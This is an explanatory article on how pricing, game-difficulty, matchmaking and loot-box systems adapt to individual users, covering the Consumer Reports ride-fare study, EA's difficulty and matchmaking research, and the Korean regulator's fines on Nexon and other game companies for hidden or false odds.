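# Detecting systems that secretly adapt odds, prices, difficulty or content against their users

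## What does it mean for a system to adapt against its user?

An adaptive system is software that treats a user differently depending on data about them or what they have done before. Games, shops, ride-hailing apps, video feeds and AI assistants can adapt the difficulty of a level, the odds of a paid draw, a price, the next video or a recommendation to each user. Much of this helps people, but some of it makes them lose money or time that they would have kept under a simpler rule. They can rarely tell, because they don't see what the system would have offered someone else.

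In March and April 2026, the US non-profit Consumer Reports had volunteers look up the same rides at nearly the same moment. Eighteen of them recorded the fare for one Uber trip in the Phoenix area at 5:47 p.m. Their quotes ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of about 38 percent, according to Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026). A rider normally sees only their own quote. Before promotions, the fares were roughly $55, $57, $58 or $60. Thirteen riders then got a "flash" promotion, either a round percentage or an odd amount such as $8.24, and five got nothing, so the promotions account for most of the spread. Uber acknowledges using personal data for promotions but denies personalizing its fares.

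### The loop

Many adaptive systems, whatever they sell, run on one loop:

1. Observe the user: device, location, past purchases, the last ten levels played.
2. Predict how this user would respond to each thing the system could do.
3. Choose the treatment with the best predicted result for the operator's goal.
4. Record what the user did.
5. Update the predictions and begin again.

*Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025) describes a commercial version with three possible actions: increase a customer's engagement (measured use), keep the customer from leaving, or promote a more expensive product. A neural network predicts the reward of each action for each customer. The system takes the action with the highest predicted reward, then feeds the customer's reaction back into the network.

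Computer scientists call this kind of set-up a contextual bandit. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) defines it formally. Each round starts with a context, which is the information the system has about the user and the situation. A policy uses that context to assign a probability to each available action. The system then draws an action with those probabilities and receives a number called the reward. It chooses partly by chance because, if it always took the action that had worked best so far, it would never test whether another worked better. The operator decides what counts as reward, and the user's interests matter only to the extent that they affect it.

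Discounts at a large online retailer show the loop at full scale. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) describes a policy that decided every day whether to offer each of more than 20 million customers 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 percent off. In a randomized test, an experiment in which a company assigns users to different prices or designs by chance, the policy raised revenue by 4.5 percent, partly through better targeting of customers who respond to promotions. The paper also models a customer who remembers the best offer of the past few days and buys more readily when that remembered offer is poor. With such a customer, the policy that earns the most in the long run makes poor offers for exactly as many days as the memory lasts, makes one good offer, and repeats. Maximizing revenue from a customer with a memory is enough to produce this pattern, even if nobody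 wishes the customer ill.

The loop also extends beyond prices. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) reports a pilot that personalized part of a fantasy-sports platform's catalogue for over 6 million users.

### Four reasons why two users get different terms

It helps to write the treatment as a function:

treatment = *f*(item, shared conditions, traits, history, chance)

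Here *f* is the rule in force at that moment. The item is the ride or the level. Shared conditions are whatever holds for everyone who asks at that place and time, such as how many drivers are free. Traits are facts about the user, history is what the user has done, and chance covers everything random. The system is adaptive if changing only the traits or the history would change the treatment in at least one situation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use the same test in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* to decide whether one variable in a causal model depends on another.

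"Treatment" has to include odds as well as results. Two players who open the same loot box (a paid random draw of virtual items in a game) will often get different prizes, but the game has treated them alike if both had the same chance of each prize.

When two users do get different terms, the function leaves four explanations, and each predicts something different about how the gap will behave.

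| Explanation | What differs between the users | How the gap behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared conditions | The moment or place of the request | Closes when both ask at the same time and place |
| Randomized test | The group a lottery put each user in | Can stay with a user while the test runs, but has no link to traits or history across many users |
| Targeting | Traits or history | Follows the data: swap the two profiles and the terms swap too |
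| Noise | Nothing that anybody chose | Comes and goes when the same user asks again |

Uber attributes the fare differences mostly to conditions that affect all riders. In its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), Uber argues that two requests for the same route a few seconds apart are different trips, because demand, traffic and the supply of drivers can change in between. That would make the differences dynamic pricing, which means changing a price for everyone as supply, demand or time changes. Uber adds that its app holds a quoted fare for a while, so two screenshots from the same minute can show prices from different moments, and that a burst of requests from volunteers may have looked like a spike in demand. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has audited both ride-hailing companies, doubted that a few dozen people would move prices much outside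 rush hour at a busy spot.

A single snapshot of prices can leave the cause of their differences unclear. Thirty-seven volunteers captured the fare for a Lyft ride across Atlanta at 8:26 p.m. Before discounts, most of the fares fell into two groups, one at $12.92 or $12.94 and the other at $14.99. Targeting, a randomized test with two arms, or an ordinary price that jumped once during that minute would each produce two such groups. A randomized test is plausible because companies in this trade may run them. When shoppers on the grocery app Instacart saw different prices for the same goods, the company attributed the differences to random assignment, as James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

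Noise can come from phones and software or from observers' mistakes. Phones lying side by side can report slightly different positions, which leads Uber's software to estimate slightly different pickups. In a Consumer Reports test, one volunteer had set the app to advance reservations, which usually cost more, and two others had entered the wrong place. After Consumer Reports removed the affected prices, the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups across 30 routes fell from 49.8 to 42.4 percent.

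These explanations can also apply at the same time. Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* that one price may contain a dynamic part, a part set from personal data and a discount on top. A contextual bandit mixes them even more, since it picks each user's treatment at random but uses that user's data to adjust the probabilities. For such a system, the useful comparison is between the probabilities each user faced, because comparing one user's result with another's is close to useless.

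### Worse off than what?

Targeting is often welcome. If a player fails the same jump ten times and the game widens the ledge without saying so, it is using that player's history, but most players would appreciate the help. Lenders and insurers need information about the individual to price risk. In Novak (2026), *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, Paul Singer, a lawyer who spent over 20 years in consumer protection at the Texas Attorney General's office, points to grocery loyalty schemes, which use a shopper's purchase history to offer lower prices. Loyalty schemes can also work against regular customers. Geoghegan and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* writer who found that the more he bought at Starbucks, the fewer discounts he got.

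These cases differ in whether the user loses by the adaptation. A system adapts *against* a user when its use of that user's traits or history leaves the user worse off than under a stated baseline. This follows Beckers and colleagues' account of harm, in which an event causes harm when it brings the value of the outcome below a default. They accept that people will disagree about the default, and count this as a merit of the definition because it shows what a dispute is really about. Their example is a patient who dies after a diagnostic system, better than human doctors on average, misses an operable tumour. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy belong in the comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, likewise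 leave the default for the analyst to supply, and their definition includes no guidance on choosing one.

For adaptive systems three baselines come up again and again.

Shoppers mostly assume they are getting the same terms as everyone else. The US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), builds on this assumption in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), which states that in many markets people reasonably expect the price that any other customer would see at the same place and time.

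If a seller publishes a price or a set of odds, the user can hold the system to those terms. The Korean loot-box cases relied on this baseline, because the draws differed from what the sellers had told players.

One way to judge whether a system adapts against its user is to ask what the user would have chosen if informed. A shopper who knew that a price was personalized might have browsed privately, gone to another shop or bought nothing. The FTC's argument that hidden personalization can be unfair relies on this reasoning, because people cannot avoid a practice they do not know about.

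The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether a system adapted against its user. On one Florida route in the Consumer Reports test, a volunteer named David saw a fare of $98.95 crossed out and replaced by $89.05, an apparent saving of $9.90. Another volunteer, Chuck, saw $65.95 for the same route with no discount, so David's fare was $23.10 higher than Chuck's. A third, Tessa, saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95, so her apparent saving of $16.13 brought her to the same price Chuck saw without a discount. Forty other riders saw fares within a few cents of $65.95.

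Consumer Reports calls discounts like Tessa's fake. Uber says the discount should be measured against the fare the same request would have drawn without the promotion. In its example, the middle fare on a route is $10, and one rider's trip costs $12 before a $1 promotion. The rider pays $11, which is still $1 above the middle fare. Tessa's screen also said "Fares lower than usual", which Uber says is a comparison with past prices, not a discount claim. M. Keith Chen, a UCLA economist who used to run economic research at Uber, looked at the Consumer Reports data and thought they did show a common baseline price. So many identical fares are hard to explain otherwise. But the data cannot show why Tessa's starting price was higher, which would also have to be established to show that Uber adapted the price against her.

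The "same terms" baseline is complicated too, because a company forced to quote one price would not necessarily choose the lowest it now offers, or even the most common one. Consumer Reports cites a 2017 study in which two University of Chicago professors found that personalized pricing could raise a test company's profits by 55 percent while lowering the price for more than 60 percent of its customers. Compared with a single price for everyone, that system works for most of its users and against a minority, so whether it works against "its users" depends on which users are meant.

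One of the FTC's hypothetical cases gives a different result under each of the three baselines. A ride-hailing company charges a rider more because it has data showing that the rider's phone has no rival app. If the company never published a fare, it has not broken any published terms. The rider is plainly worse off than other riders. Whether the rider is also worse off than they would have been with an informed choice depends on whether they would have installed the rival app and what it would have charged.

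### Who can see what

A single user has trouble noticing any of this because they see only the treatment they receive, not the one that a different person, or the same person with a different past, would have received. Few users make even the easiest comparison. Fossett, Luca and Xu audited Uber and Lyft fares in New York City and found that people who open one app open the other on the same day only 16.1 percent of the time. Repeating a request does not help much, because a minute later the shared conditions have changed, the random factors have new values, and the first request is part of the user's history. The loop also keeps updating *f*, so a pattern that a user worked out last month may no longer hold.

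Pooling observations from many users reveals more than one user can see alone. Researchers who see only what users see have *outside access*, as Consumer Reports did with its 174 volunteers. They could show that fares differed and by how much, but they couldn't observe driver supply, routing or network delay, which Uber's explanation depends on. Outsiders can also read patents. Lyft's describe a score for a rider's willingness to pay, which is the most a given buyer would pay for a given item. A patent shows what a company has considered doing, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it does.

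*Inside access* means seeing the code, the model, the logs or the internal documents. The difference between the two kinds of access became clear in June 2026, when Uber identified the volunteers from the anonymized test data, checked Consumer Reports' work line by line against its own records, and found the three data-collection mistakes. Consumer Reports had no way to check Uber's work. With inside access, an investigator can see directly whether traits or history enter *f*, or at least run the system twice with only those inputs changed, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

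Companies seldom grant such access voluntarily. Uber calls the information sensitive intellectual property, and Lyft calls it proprietary. *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC ordered Uber, Lyft and seven other companies to disclose within 45 days how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The FTC sent earlier orders in 2024 to consultancies and software firms that supply pricing tools, but now says it learned nothing about actual pricing decisions from those orders.

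## How do games adjust difficulty and opponents, and who gains?

Game companies have published more about their adaptive systems than ride-hailing companies have. Engineers at Electronic Arts (EA), the company behind the FIFA and Madden sports games, have published the formulas for a system that picks a level's difficulty and another that picks a player's opponent. Another company let marketing researchers analyse a randomized test on 330,000 of its mobile-game players. When such a system causes a player to lose a level or face a lopsided match, the result looks much like bad luck to the player.

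### Choosing the difficulty of a level

Dynamic difficulty adjustment automatically changes a game's difficulty in response to the player. Early versions mostly responded to signs that a player was struggling. Hamlet, a system that ran on the engine of the shooter *Half-Life*, predicted when a player was about to run short of supplies and adjusted the game to prevent it. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) objected that such adjustments help in the moment but don't determine how easy the game should be in the long run. They chose difficulty to maximize the total number of rounds a player would play before finishing the game or leaving it.

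EA used the method in a mobile puzzle with more than 200 levels. The player swaps neighbouring pieces to line up three of one colour, and has to beat each level to open the next. The method has four steps:

1. Describe the player's position by level and attempt. Someone on a fourth try at level 30 is in the state (30, 4).
2. Use past players' records to estimate how many people leave after a win in that state and how many leave after a loss. EA counted seven days without play as leaving.
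3. Work backward from the last level to find the win probability in each state that gives the most expected rounds.
4. When the player starts a round, send a starting board whose past win rate is close to that target.

A player in state (*k*, *t*) can win and move to the first attempt at the next level, lose and try again, or leave. Write *w* for the probability of winning, *a* for the share of players who leave after a win and *b* for the share who leave after a loss. The expected number of rounds still to come, counting the present one, is then

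*R*(*k*, *t*) = 1 + *w*(1 − *a*) *R*(*k*+1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*) *R*(*k*, *t*+1)

The company controls only *w*, within the range its boards allow. Because the formula is linear in *w*, the best value of *w* always lies at one end of that range. The method picks the easiest board if (1 − *a*) *R*(*k*+1, 1) is larger than (1 − *b*) *R*(*k*, *t*+1), and the hardest board if the first quantity is smaller.

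In an invented example, a player near the end of the game can expect 20 more rounds after a win and 21 after a loss if they keep playing, since a loss means trying the same level again. If 2 percent of players leave after a win and 3 percent after a loss, a win leads to 19.6 expected rounds and a loss to about 20.4, so this player gets the hardest board. A few failures later, 8 percent leave after a loss and those who stay can expect 20 rounds. A loss now leads to only 18.4 expected rounds, so the player gets the easiest board.

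Hard boards raise the total number of rounds played only when few rounds remain or when a loss hardly bothers the player. When hundreds of rounds remain, even a small added risk of quitting loses more expected rounds than the one extra round adds. So if losing drives people away noticeably more than winning does, the method will give them easier boards through most of the game. The last level is an exception because finishing the game counts as zero further rounds, so the formula gives the hardest board on every attempt until the model's limit of 30. Xue and colleagues picked rounds as the goal partly to keep the method from rushing players to the end with easy levels. They don't report how often the live system chose hard boards.

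EA could change difficulty without changing a level's stated goal because each round started from one of 100 numbered arrangements of pieces. On one level, players won 75 percent of rounds on the easiest arrangement and 15 percent on the hardest, or about 1.3 attempts per win compared with 6.7. Xue and colleagues wanted to hide the adjustment from players because those who notice the help lose some of their sense of accomplishment. *Dynamic difficulty adjustment* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2018), an EA patent that names several of the same engineers, also covers versions in which the change is "undetectable by a user".

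EA then ran a randomized test in the live game. The control group got arrangements at random, as before, and the treated group got the ones the method recommended. EA raised the treated share from 10 to 40 to 70 percent of players over about six months. Treated players played 4.4 to 7.9 percent more rounds, depending on the phase and the type of phone. Their total playing time rose by up to 9 percent, the figure most often quoted for this work. In-game spending did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the groups. Xue and colleagues suspect that this is because the players the method kept had been at high risk of leaving, and such players seldom pay.

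The method got live players to play longer, and EA says it used it in several games. The test measured rounds, minutes and revenue, so it is harder to tell whether the extra time made players better off. Recommendation feeds raise the same problem when their goal is engagement. *Rethinking dynamic difficulty adjustment for video game design*, a literature review by Guo, Thawonmas and Ren, found that difficulty adjustment has had mixed results for players' experience.

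### Do harder games earn more?

Free games sell help with hard levels, so many players reasonably suspect that developers make levels hard to increase those sales. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, studied a puzzle game much like EA's, in which players can buy coins to spend on "extras" that make a level easier. From level 40, the game also has a gate after every 20 levels, where players must wait five days or spend about a dollar's worth of coins to continue.

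In the game's ordinary records for the first 100 levels, players were more likely to spend real money during a round on harder levels (a correlation of 0.55). The share of players who stopped playing for at least 30 days was even more strongly correlated with difficulty (0.88). It is hard to tell from these correlations alone whether an easier game would earn more or less.

The company had run a randomized test that could be used to answer this. The test covered players who had passed level 20 and played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, which the company took as a sign that they might leave. The company assigned 41.8 percent of them to easier boards and left the rest at the default difficulty. Every midnight, the system counted each treated player's rounds over the past seven days and set the next day's boards accordingly. Players just under 20 rounds got a 20 percent higher chance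 of matching colours side by side and a 10 percent higher chance of special pieces. For those with five rounds or fewer, the increases were 100 and 45 percent.

| First treated day and after | Default difficulty | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a round | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played that day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
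| Chance of using an extra in a given round | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase that day, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |

In each round, treated players needed less help and used fewer extras. But they played more rounds, so they made more purchases in total, even on the first day. In rounds played while stopped at a gate, their chance of spending real money also rose, from 0.105 to 0.124 percent. Ascarza and colleagues think that players who have just made good progress want to keep going. Over 30 days, the treated group played about ten more rounds per person and spent more money, which the company had not expected.

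Ascarza and colleagues estimate the gain at 7 or 8 cents per player over the 30 days, about four-fifths of it from purchases and the rest from advertising. The estimate is rough because it relies on an average purchase of $4.21 and an assumed 1.4 cents of advertising revenue per round. The gain from players who had bought something before level 20 was more than twice the average.

This is good evidence that making games harder is not always more profitable. It is weaker evidence about devoted players, because the test excluded anyone who was playing a lot and never made the game harder than the default. Ascarza and colleagues say they cannot tell how the system would affect more active users. A company might still earn more by slowing the progress of keen players who will pay to advance.

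The treated players got a better deal than in the default game, since they faced easier boards and the gates cost the same. Regular players missed out, as regular customers did with the Starbucks discounts. A player who knew the rule could have stayed away for a week and come back to the easiest boards in the game.

### Choosing the opponent

A game can make a puzzle easier for one player without making it harder for anyone else. In a match between two people, raising one player's chance of winning lowers the other's, so a system that picks opponents also determines who gets the favorable matches.

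Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill. In *EOMM* (engagement optimized matchmaking), Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017) proposed pairing them so that as few as possible stop playing. They started from data on one of EA's games, which showed how the risk of a player leaving varied with the results of their last three matches. After three losses, 5.1 percent of players stopped for at least a week, compared with 3.7 percent after three wins. The lowest rates, 2.6 to 2.7 percent, were in groups that included players who had lost twice and then won.

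For each possible pair, the system uses the two players' skill ratings to estimate the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. It looks up each player's churn risk after each result, weights these risks by the chances, and adds the two players' figures together. It then searches for the set of pairs with the lowest total:

total risk = sum over all pairs (*i*, *j*) of [*c*(*i*, *j*) + *c*(*j*, *i*)]

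where *c*(*i*, *j*) is the churn risk of player *i* after a match against *j*. Mathematicians call this a minimum weight perfect matching, and standard algorithms solve it quickly.

This example uses the churn figures from EA's table and made-up skill levels for four players. Ana and Ben are strong and have each just lost twice, while Cem and Dee are weaker and have each just won twice. Players of equal skill each win half the time, a strong player beats a weaker one 90 percent of the time, and there are no draws.

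| Player | Risk after a win | Risk after a loss | Risk in an even match | Risk in a strong–weak match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (strong, two losses) | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.90% | 2.94% |
| Ben (strong, two losses) | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.90% | 2.94% |
| Cem (weaker, two wins) | 3.7% | 4.9% | 4.30% | 4.78% |
| Dee (weaker, two wins) | 3.7% | 4.9% | 4.30% | 4.78% |
| Total | | | 16.40% | 15.44% |

Skill matching pairs Ana with Ben and Cem with Dee. EOMM pairs Ana with Cem and Ben with Dee (swapping Cem and Dee gives the same result). In a hundred such groups of four, about one fewer player leaves under EOMM, but Cem's and Dee's chances of winning fall from 50 to 10 percent. EOMM gives them the likely losses because a loss adds only 1.2 percentage points to their risk of leaving, against 2.4 for Ana or Ben. If the baseline is an even match, this is adaptation against a user in the strict sense, because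 Cem is worse off due to his own recent results.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when skill matching is the best rule. Suppose a player's chance of leaving depends only on the result of the next match, and even matches produce more draws. Skill matching is then the best rule if two players who draw are together less likely to leave than a winner and a loser, and the worst if they are more likely to leave. In the game they studied, about a fifth of matches were draws regardless of the skill gap between the players, so this argument gave little support for even matches.

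Chen and colleagues tested EOMM only in simulation. They used 36.9 million real matches to fit a model predicting which players would not play again within eight hours, then paired players in simulated pools of 100 to 500 using different matching rules. On average, EOMM kept about 0.7 percent more players per round than skill matching, although skill matching kept more in pools of 100. They calculate that the gain would compound to 15 percent over 20 rounds, but they never simulated consecutive rounds with the same players.

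The simulation also favored EOMM, because the same churn model chose the pairs and then decided which simulated players left. It shows that the search works if the model is accurate, but it doesn't test whether real players would behave as the model predicts. Chen and colleagues also note that an operator could change the goal from retention to spending without changing the rest of the method.

A newer study extends the idea from one match to a whole series. Mingliu Chen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei modelled how each result changes a player's mood and their prospects in later skill-matched games, and chose pairings to keep people playing in the long run. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds* (2026) reports that they analysed 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess and found 4 to 6 percent more engagement than under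 skill matching. Under certain theoretical conditions, the gain reached 50 percent. These figures also come from an analysis of recorded matches, and INFORMS mentions no live trial.

The study found that "pay-to-win" games, which sell advantages in play, can raise total engagement under specific conditions, because selling advantages changes the spread of skill among players. Someone who doesn't pay and loses more often as a result could be worse off even if total engagement rises. The study also found that better matchmaking could work as well as computer-controlled opponents, or better, while using fewer of them.

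### Matching players to sell them things

The best-known proposal for using matchmaking to sell items is a patent that Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, filed in 2015 and received in October 2017. In the main claim of *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games*, the system finds an item that a player doesn't own but might want, judging by the player's profile or by how useful the item is on a particular level. It then puts the player in a match with someone who owns the item and records whether the player buys it. The patent's summary gives the example of a junior player who meets an expert and wants the expert's weapons.

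According to GameSpot's *Activision Clarifies Its Patent For Encouraging Microtransactions*, the patent's description also says that the system could place a player who has just bought an item in a match that suits it, so that the item seems like money well spent. The buyer would enjoy such a match but get a false idea of the item's worth, and the opponents would be there partly to make the item look good.

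Activision told the magazine *Game Informer* that the patent was exploratory, came from a research team independent of its game studios, and had "not been implemented in-game" (Gwaltney, 2017, *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*). No public evidence contradicts this statement, but it comes from the company itself and describes the situation in 2017.

In 2024 Activision began publishing papers on how *Call of Duty* matchmaking works. Its *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes connection quality as the most critical factor and skill as one of several others. Other factors include the maps a player has seen recently and whether voice chat is on, according to PC Gamer's *Unprecedented 'inside look' at Call of Duty matchmaking debunks fan theories*.

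In a randomized test in early 2024, Activision loosened skill matching for half the players of *Modern Warfare III* in North America without telling them (Game Developer, *Deprioritizing skill-based matchmaking turned Call of Duty into the bad place*, 2024). Ninety percent of players then came back less often, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking*. In other randomized tests, Activision tightened skill matching beyond its usual setting. VGC's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* reports that the bottom 80 percent of players became more likely to return and the best players more likely to drop out. Activision did not adopt the tighter setting.

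Activision compared stricter and looser skill matching but never reported a test of pairings chosen to minimize churn, so these results don't refute EOMM. They do show that changing how strictly the game matches by skill shifts good matches from one group of players to another. Strong players gain when matching is loose, since they meet weaker opponents, and most other players gain when it is tight. Activision has also considered a separate mode that ignores skill, but it predicts in *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) that weaker and average players would avoid it, leaving the strong ones to play each other.

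### The lawsuit over EA's sports games

In November 2020 three players sued EA in a federal court in California. They alleged that EA secretly used its patented difficulty adjustment in the Ultimate Team modes of its FIFA, Madden and NHL games, where people build a team of athletes from loot boxes called packs. They said this made their teams perform below the athletes' published ratings and so pushed players to buy more packs.

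EA denied the allegation, and the plaintiffs dropped the case in early 2021. EA says they did so after it gave them detailed technical information and let them speak to its engineers, which confirmed that Ultimate Team contained no difficulty adjustment. GameSpot's *EA Patent On Adaptive Difficulty System Outlines Ways To Keep You Playing* notes that EA also states on its website that the Madden, FIFA and NHL series do not use the technology.

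The plaintiffs' withdrawal is some evidence in EA's favor, because they had every reason to continue if the engineers' answers had supported them. But no court ruled on whether the games adjusted difficulty, and EA did not publish the technical material, so other players have to rely on the company's description of it.

The patent was a poor guide to which games used the technology. EA adjusted difficulty in mobile puzzle games, and its engineers published a description of the system. But the lawsuit concerned sports games, and nobody has shown that those games used it. Even if the plaintiffs had proved that a sports game adjusted difficulty, they would still have had to show that this made them lose or spend more. There is much more public evidence of secret changes to the odds of paid draws.

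## How have the odds of paid draws been changed in secret?

Much of the public evidence about secretly changed odds comes from South Korea. Its competition and consumer regulator, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), has fined at least seven game companies for misstating loot box odds or hiding changes to them. In these cases the KFTC established the real odds, which players could only estimate from their own draws.

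### How a server draws a prize

A loot box seems to open on the player's screen, but in an online game the company's server normally settles the result before the animation starts:

1. The player pays, and the game sends the server a request for a draw.
2. The server loads the table for that box, which gives each item a number called a weight.
3. The server generates a random number and uses it to pick an item. Items with larger weights come up more often.
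4. The server adds the item to the player's account, records the draw and sends the result to the screen.

The chance of drawing item *i* is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights:

*P*(*i*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₘ)

Suppose a box contains a sword with weight 10, a shield with weight 190 and a potion with weight 800. The sword's chance is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. The company can change that chance in four ways:

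- It can edit the weight. Lowering it from 10 to 5 cuts the chance to about 0.5 percent.
- It can exclude the sword, which makes the chance zero even if the sword still appears in the advertisement for the box.
- It can make the weight depend on the player's draw count, for example by keeping it at zero until the hundredth paid draw.
- It can make the weight depend on the player's profile, meaning what the company has inferred about them. The weight could be 5 for someone likely to keep paying and 20 for someone likely to leave.

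If the company only edits weights or excludes items, every player still faces the same odds. The published odds may be false, but the box is not adaptive, and two players who compare their treatment will find no difference. The odds do depend on the user if the company sets them using each player's draw count or profile.

### Nexon's Cubes

The largest case concerns *MapleStory*, an online role-playing game from Nexon, the top online game company in Korea by domestic sales. In May 2010 Nexon began selling an item called a Cube for about 2,000 won (roughly $1.50) a draw. A Cube replaces the bonuses on a piece of a character's equipment with new random ones. A player who dislikes the result can buy another Cube.

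At launch, every bonus was equally likely, according to the KFTC findings reported in KED Global's *Nexon fined over MapleStory in-game item selling* (2024). Nexon then changed the odds several times without telling players. The Korean broadcaster JIBS gives the exact dates of the first two changes, and TechRaptor's *Nexon apologizes after regulator imposes 9 million fine for violations in MapleStory* describes the later ones:

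- On 15 September 2010, Nexon made the most popular bonuses less likely than the rest.
- From 4 August 2011 to 4 March 2021, it made some of the most wanted results impossible. These were certain bonuses appearing twice on the same item.
- In 2013 and again in 2016, it lowered the chance that a Black Cube, one type of Cube, would raise an item to "Legendary" rank.

In August 2011, the month in which it removed the double bonuses, Nexon posted a notice stating that the Cubes had not changed.

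Players can't easily tell an impossible result from a rare one. Suppose, for illustration, that a bonus has a 5 percent chance of appearing in each of two slots, so that a Cube that follows these odds gives the bonus in both slots once in 400 tries. A player who spends 400,000 won on 200 Cubes has about a 61 percent chance of never getting this double. Someone who never saw it therefore had no particular reason to think that Nexon had removed it.

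The KFTC also found internal messages about what to tell players. The Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Probability Items... Nexon Hit with 'Largest Ever' 11.6 Billion Won Fine* quotes one describing the changes as "something users can discover through adventure". Another was an instruction to staff not to reply quickly to questions about the odds, because a quick reply would only make customers write again sooner. These messages, which data on draws could not have revealed, are strong evidence that Nexon chose to stay silent.

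Nexon sold about 550 billion won of Cubes between September 2010 and March 2021, around 30 percent of the game's revenue. In January 2024 the KFTC fined the company 11.6 billion won ($8.9 million), about 2 percent of those sales. It was the largest fine ever under Korea's e-commerce law. The order also covered *Bubble Fighter*, where Nexon had worsened the odds of an item used in a bingo event and posted false notices about it. The KFTC had already fined Nexon 939 million won in 2018 over random items in the shooter *Sudden Attack*.

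### How the Cube odds came to light

*MapleStory* players had spent years trying to work out the game's hidden rules. *Learnings From The Case of Maple Refugees* (Park, Denoo and colleagues, 2023) describes how players pooled the results of upgrades they had paid for and agreed on which bonuses were hardest to get. But Nexon published no odds for any of the game's paid random features before 2021, so players had no official figures to test their results against.

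In February 2021 a patch note, the list of changes that comes with a game update, set off a player revolt. Because the pandemic prevented large gatherings, players raised money to rent trucks that displayed their protest messages. By unverified estimates, as many as 400,000 people left the game. Nexon then published the Cube odds, and in March 2021 the KFTC opened an investigation on its own initiative. Pooled statistics had given players grounds for suspicion, but only Nexon's disclosure and the investigation established what the company had changed and when.

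### Nexon's defence and the courts

Nexon argues that the fine punishes it retroactively because, between 2010 and 2016, game companies around the world did not publish odds and no law required them to. The Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Faces 11.6 Billion Won Fine for 'Probability Manipulation'* reports that Hwang Sung-ki, a law professor at Hanyang University, supported the company, arguing that it was disproportionate to penalize it for past silence when it had since published its odds voluntarily.

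That argument has some force, because a company that expects a fine for old changes has a reason to keep its odds hidden. But it is a much weaker excuse for the August 2011 notice, because a company with no duty to publish its odds can still be at fault for saying they are unchanged when they aren't. The KFTC takes the broader view that hiding information important to buyers was already illegal under the e-commerce law, whether or not a separate law required companies to publish odds.

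Nexon sued to overturn the fine. At the Seoul High Court, it called its conduct a simple omission and denied deceiving anyone, according to Inven Global's *Nexon's MapleStory Appeals Fine as Seoul High Court Resumes Hearing in April*. The judges consider the legal status of an omission a difficult question. In July 2026 they postponed their ruling for the third time, according to NewsTomato's *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 116억 과징금 선고 9월로 연기* (2026). A lawyer who had worked on an earlier case against Nexon told the outlet that the court seemed more likely to adjust the fine than to cancel it. The judges did not rule on the new date, 2 September, but reopened the case and set another hearing for 28 October, according to 정 (2026) in *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로*.

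Players have done slightly better in the civil courts. In November 2024 the Supreme Court upheld an order for Nexon to refund one player 550,000 won (about $390), or 5 percent of the 11 million won the player had spent on the game, as reported in The Korea Times' *Supreme Court rules against Nexon in suit over deceptive practices* (2024). The courts accepted that Nexon's failure to announce the changes was deceptive, but the player's loss was hard to calculate. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Antitrust Litigation 2025*, explain that the appeal court settled on 5 percent after considering the nature of the game, the player's motives and the scale of the purchases.

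Nexon paid a much larger sum, about 21.9 billion won, after accepting the outcome of a collective mediation case that the Korea Consumer Agency brought for about 5,800 players. The payment was a record for this kind of mediation. Nexon had stopped selling Cubes within a week or so of the fine. Players now reset their bonuses with in-game currency, as The Asia Business Daily's *Over 10 Billion Won Fine Imposed* reports.

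### Four companies that published false odds

Nexon published no odds for its Cubes during the years in question, while four other Korean companies published odds that were wrong. The details in this table come from The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 7 Years of Manipulating Probability-Based Items* and *KFTC Sanctions Krafton and Com2uS for Manipulating Probability-Based Item Drop Rates*, and MLex's *South Korean gaming companies fined for misleading loot-box probabilities* (2025).

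| Company and game | Published odds against real odds | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity, *Ragnarok Online* | Published odds up to 8 times the real ones | March 2017 to March 2024 |
| Wemade, *Night Crows* | Published odds up to 3 times the real ones | December 2023 to March 2024 |
| Krafton, *PUBG* | 0.1414 to 0.7576% for each of 31 components; really 0% | 18 to 43 days |
| Krafton, *PUBG* | Guaranteed component on the fifth purchase after four failures; really a 9% chance | 18 to 43 days |
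| Com2uS, *Starseed: Asnia Trigger* | 24% chance of an equipment upgrade; really 0% | 18 to 43 days |

Krafton's false guarantee differs from the other cases. Buyers thought a win was certain after four failures, so those who had failed four times had the strongest reason to pay again.

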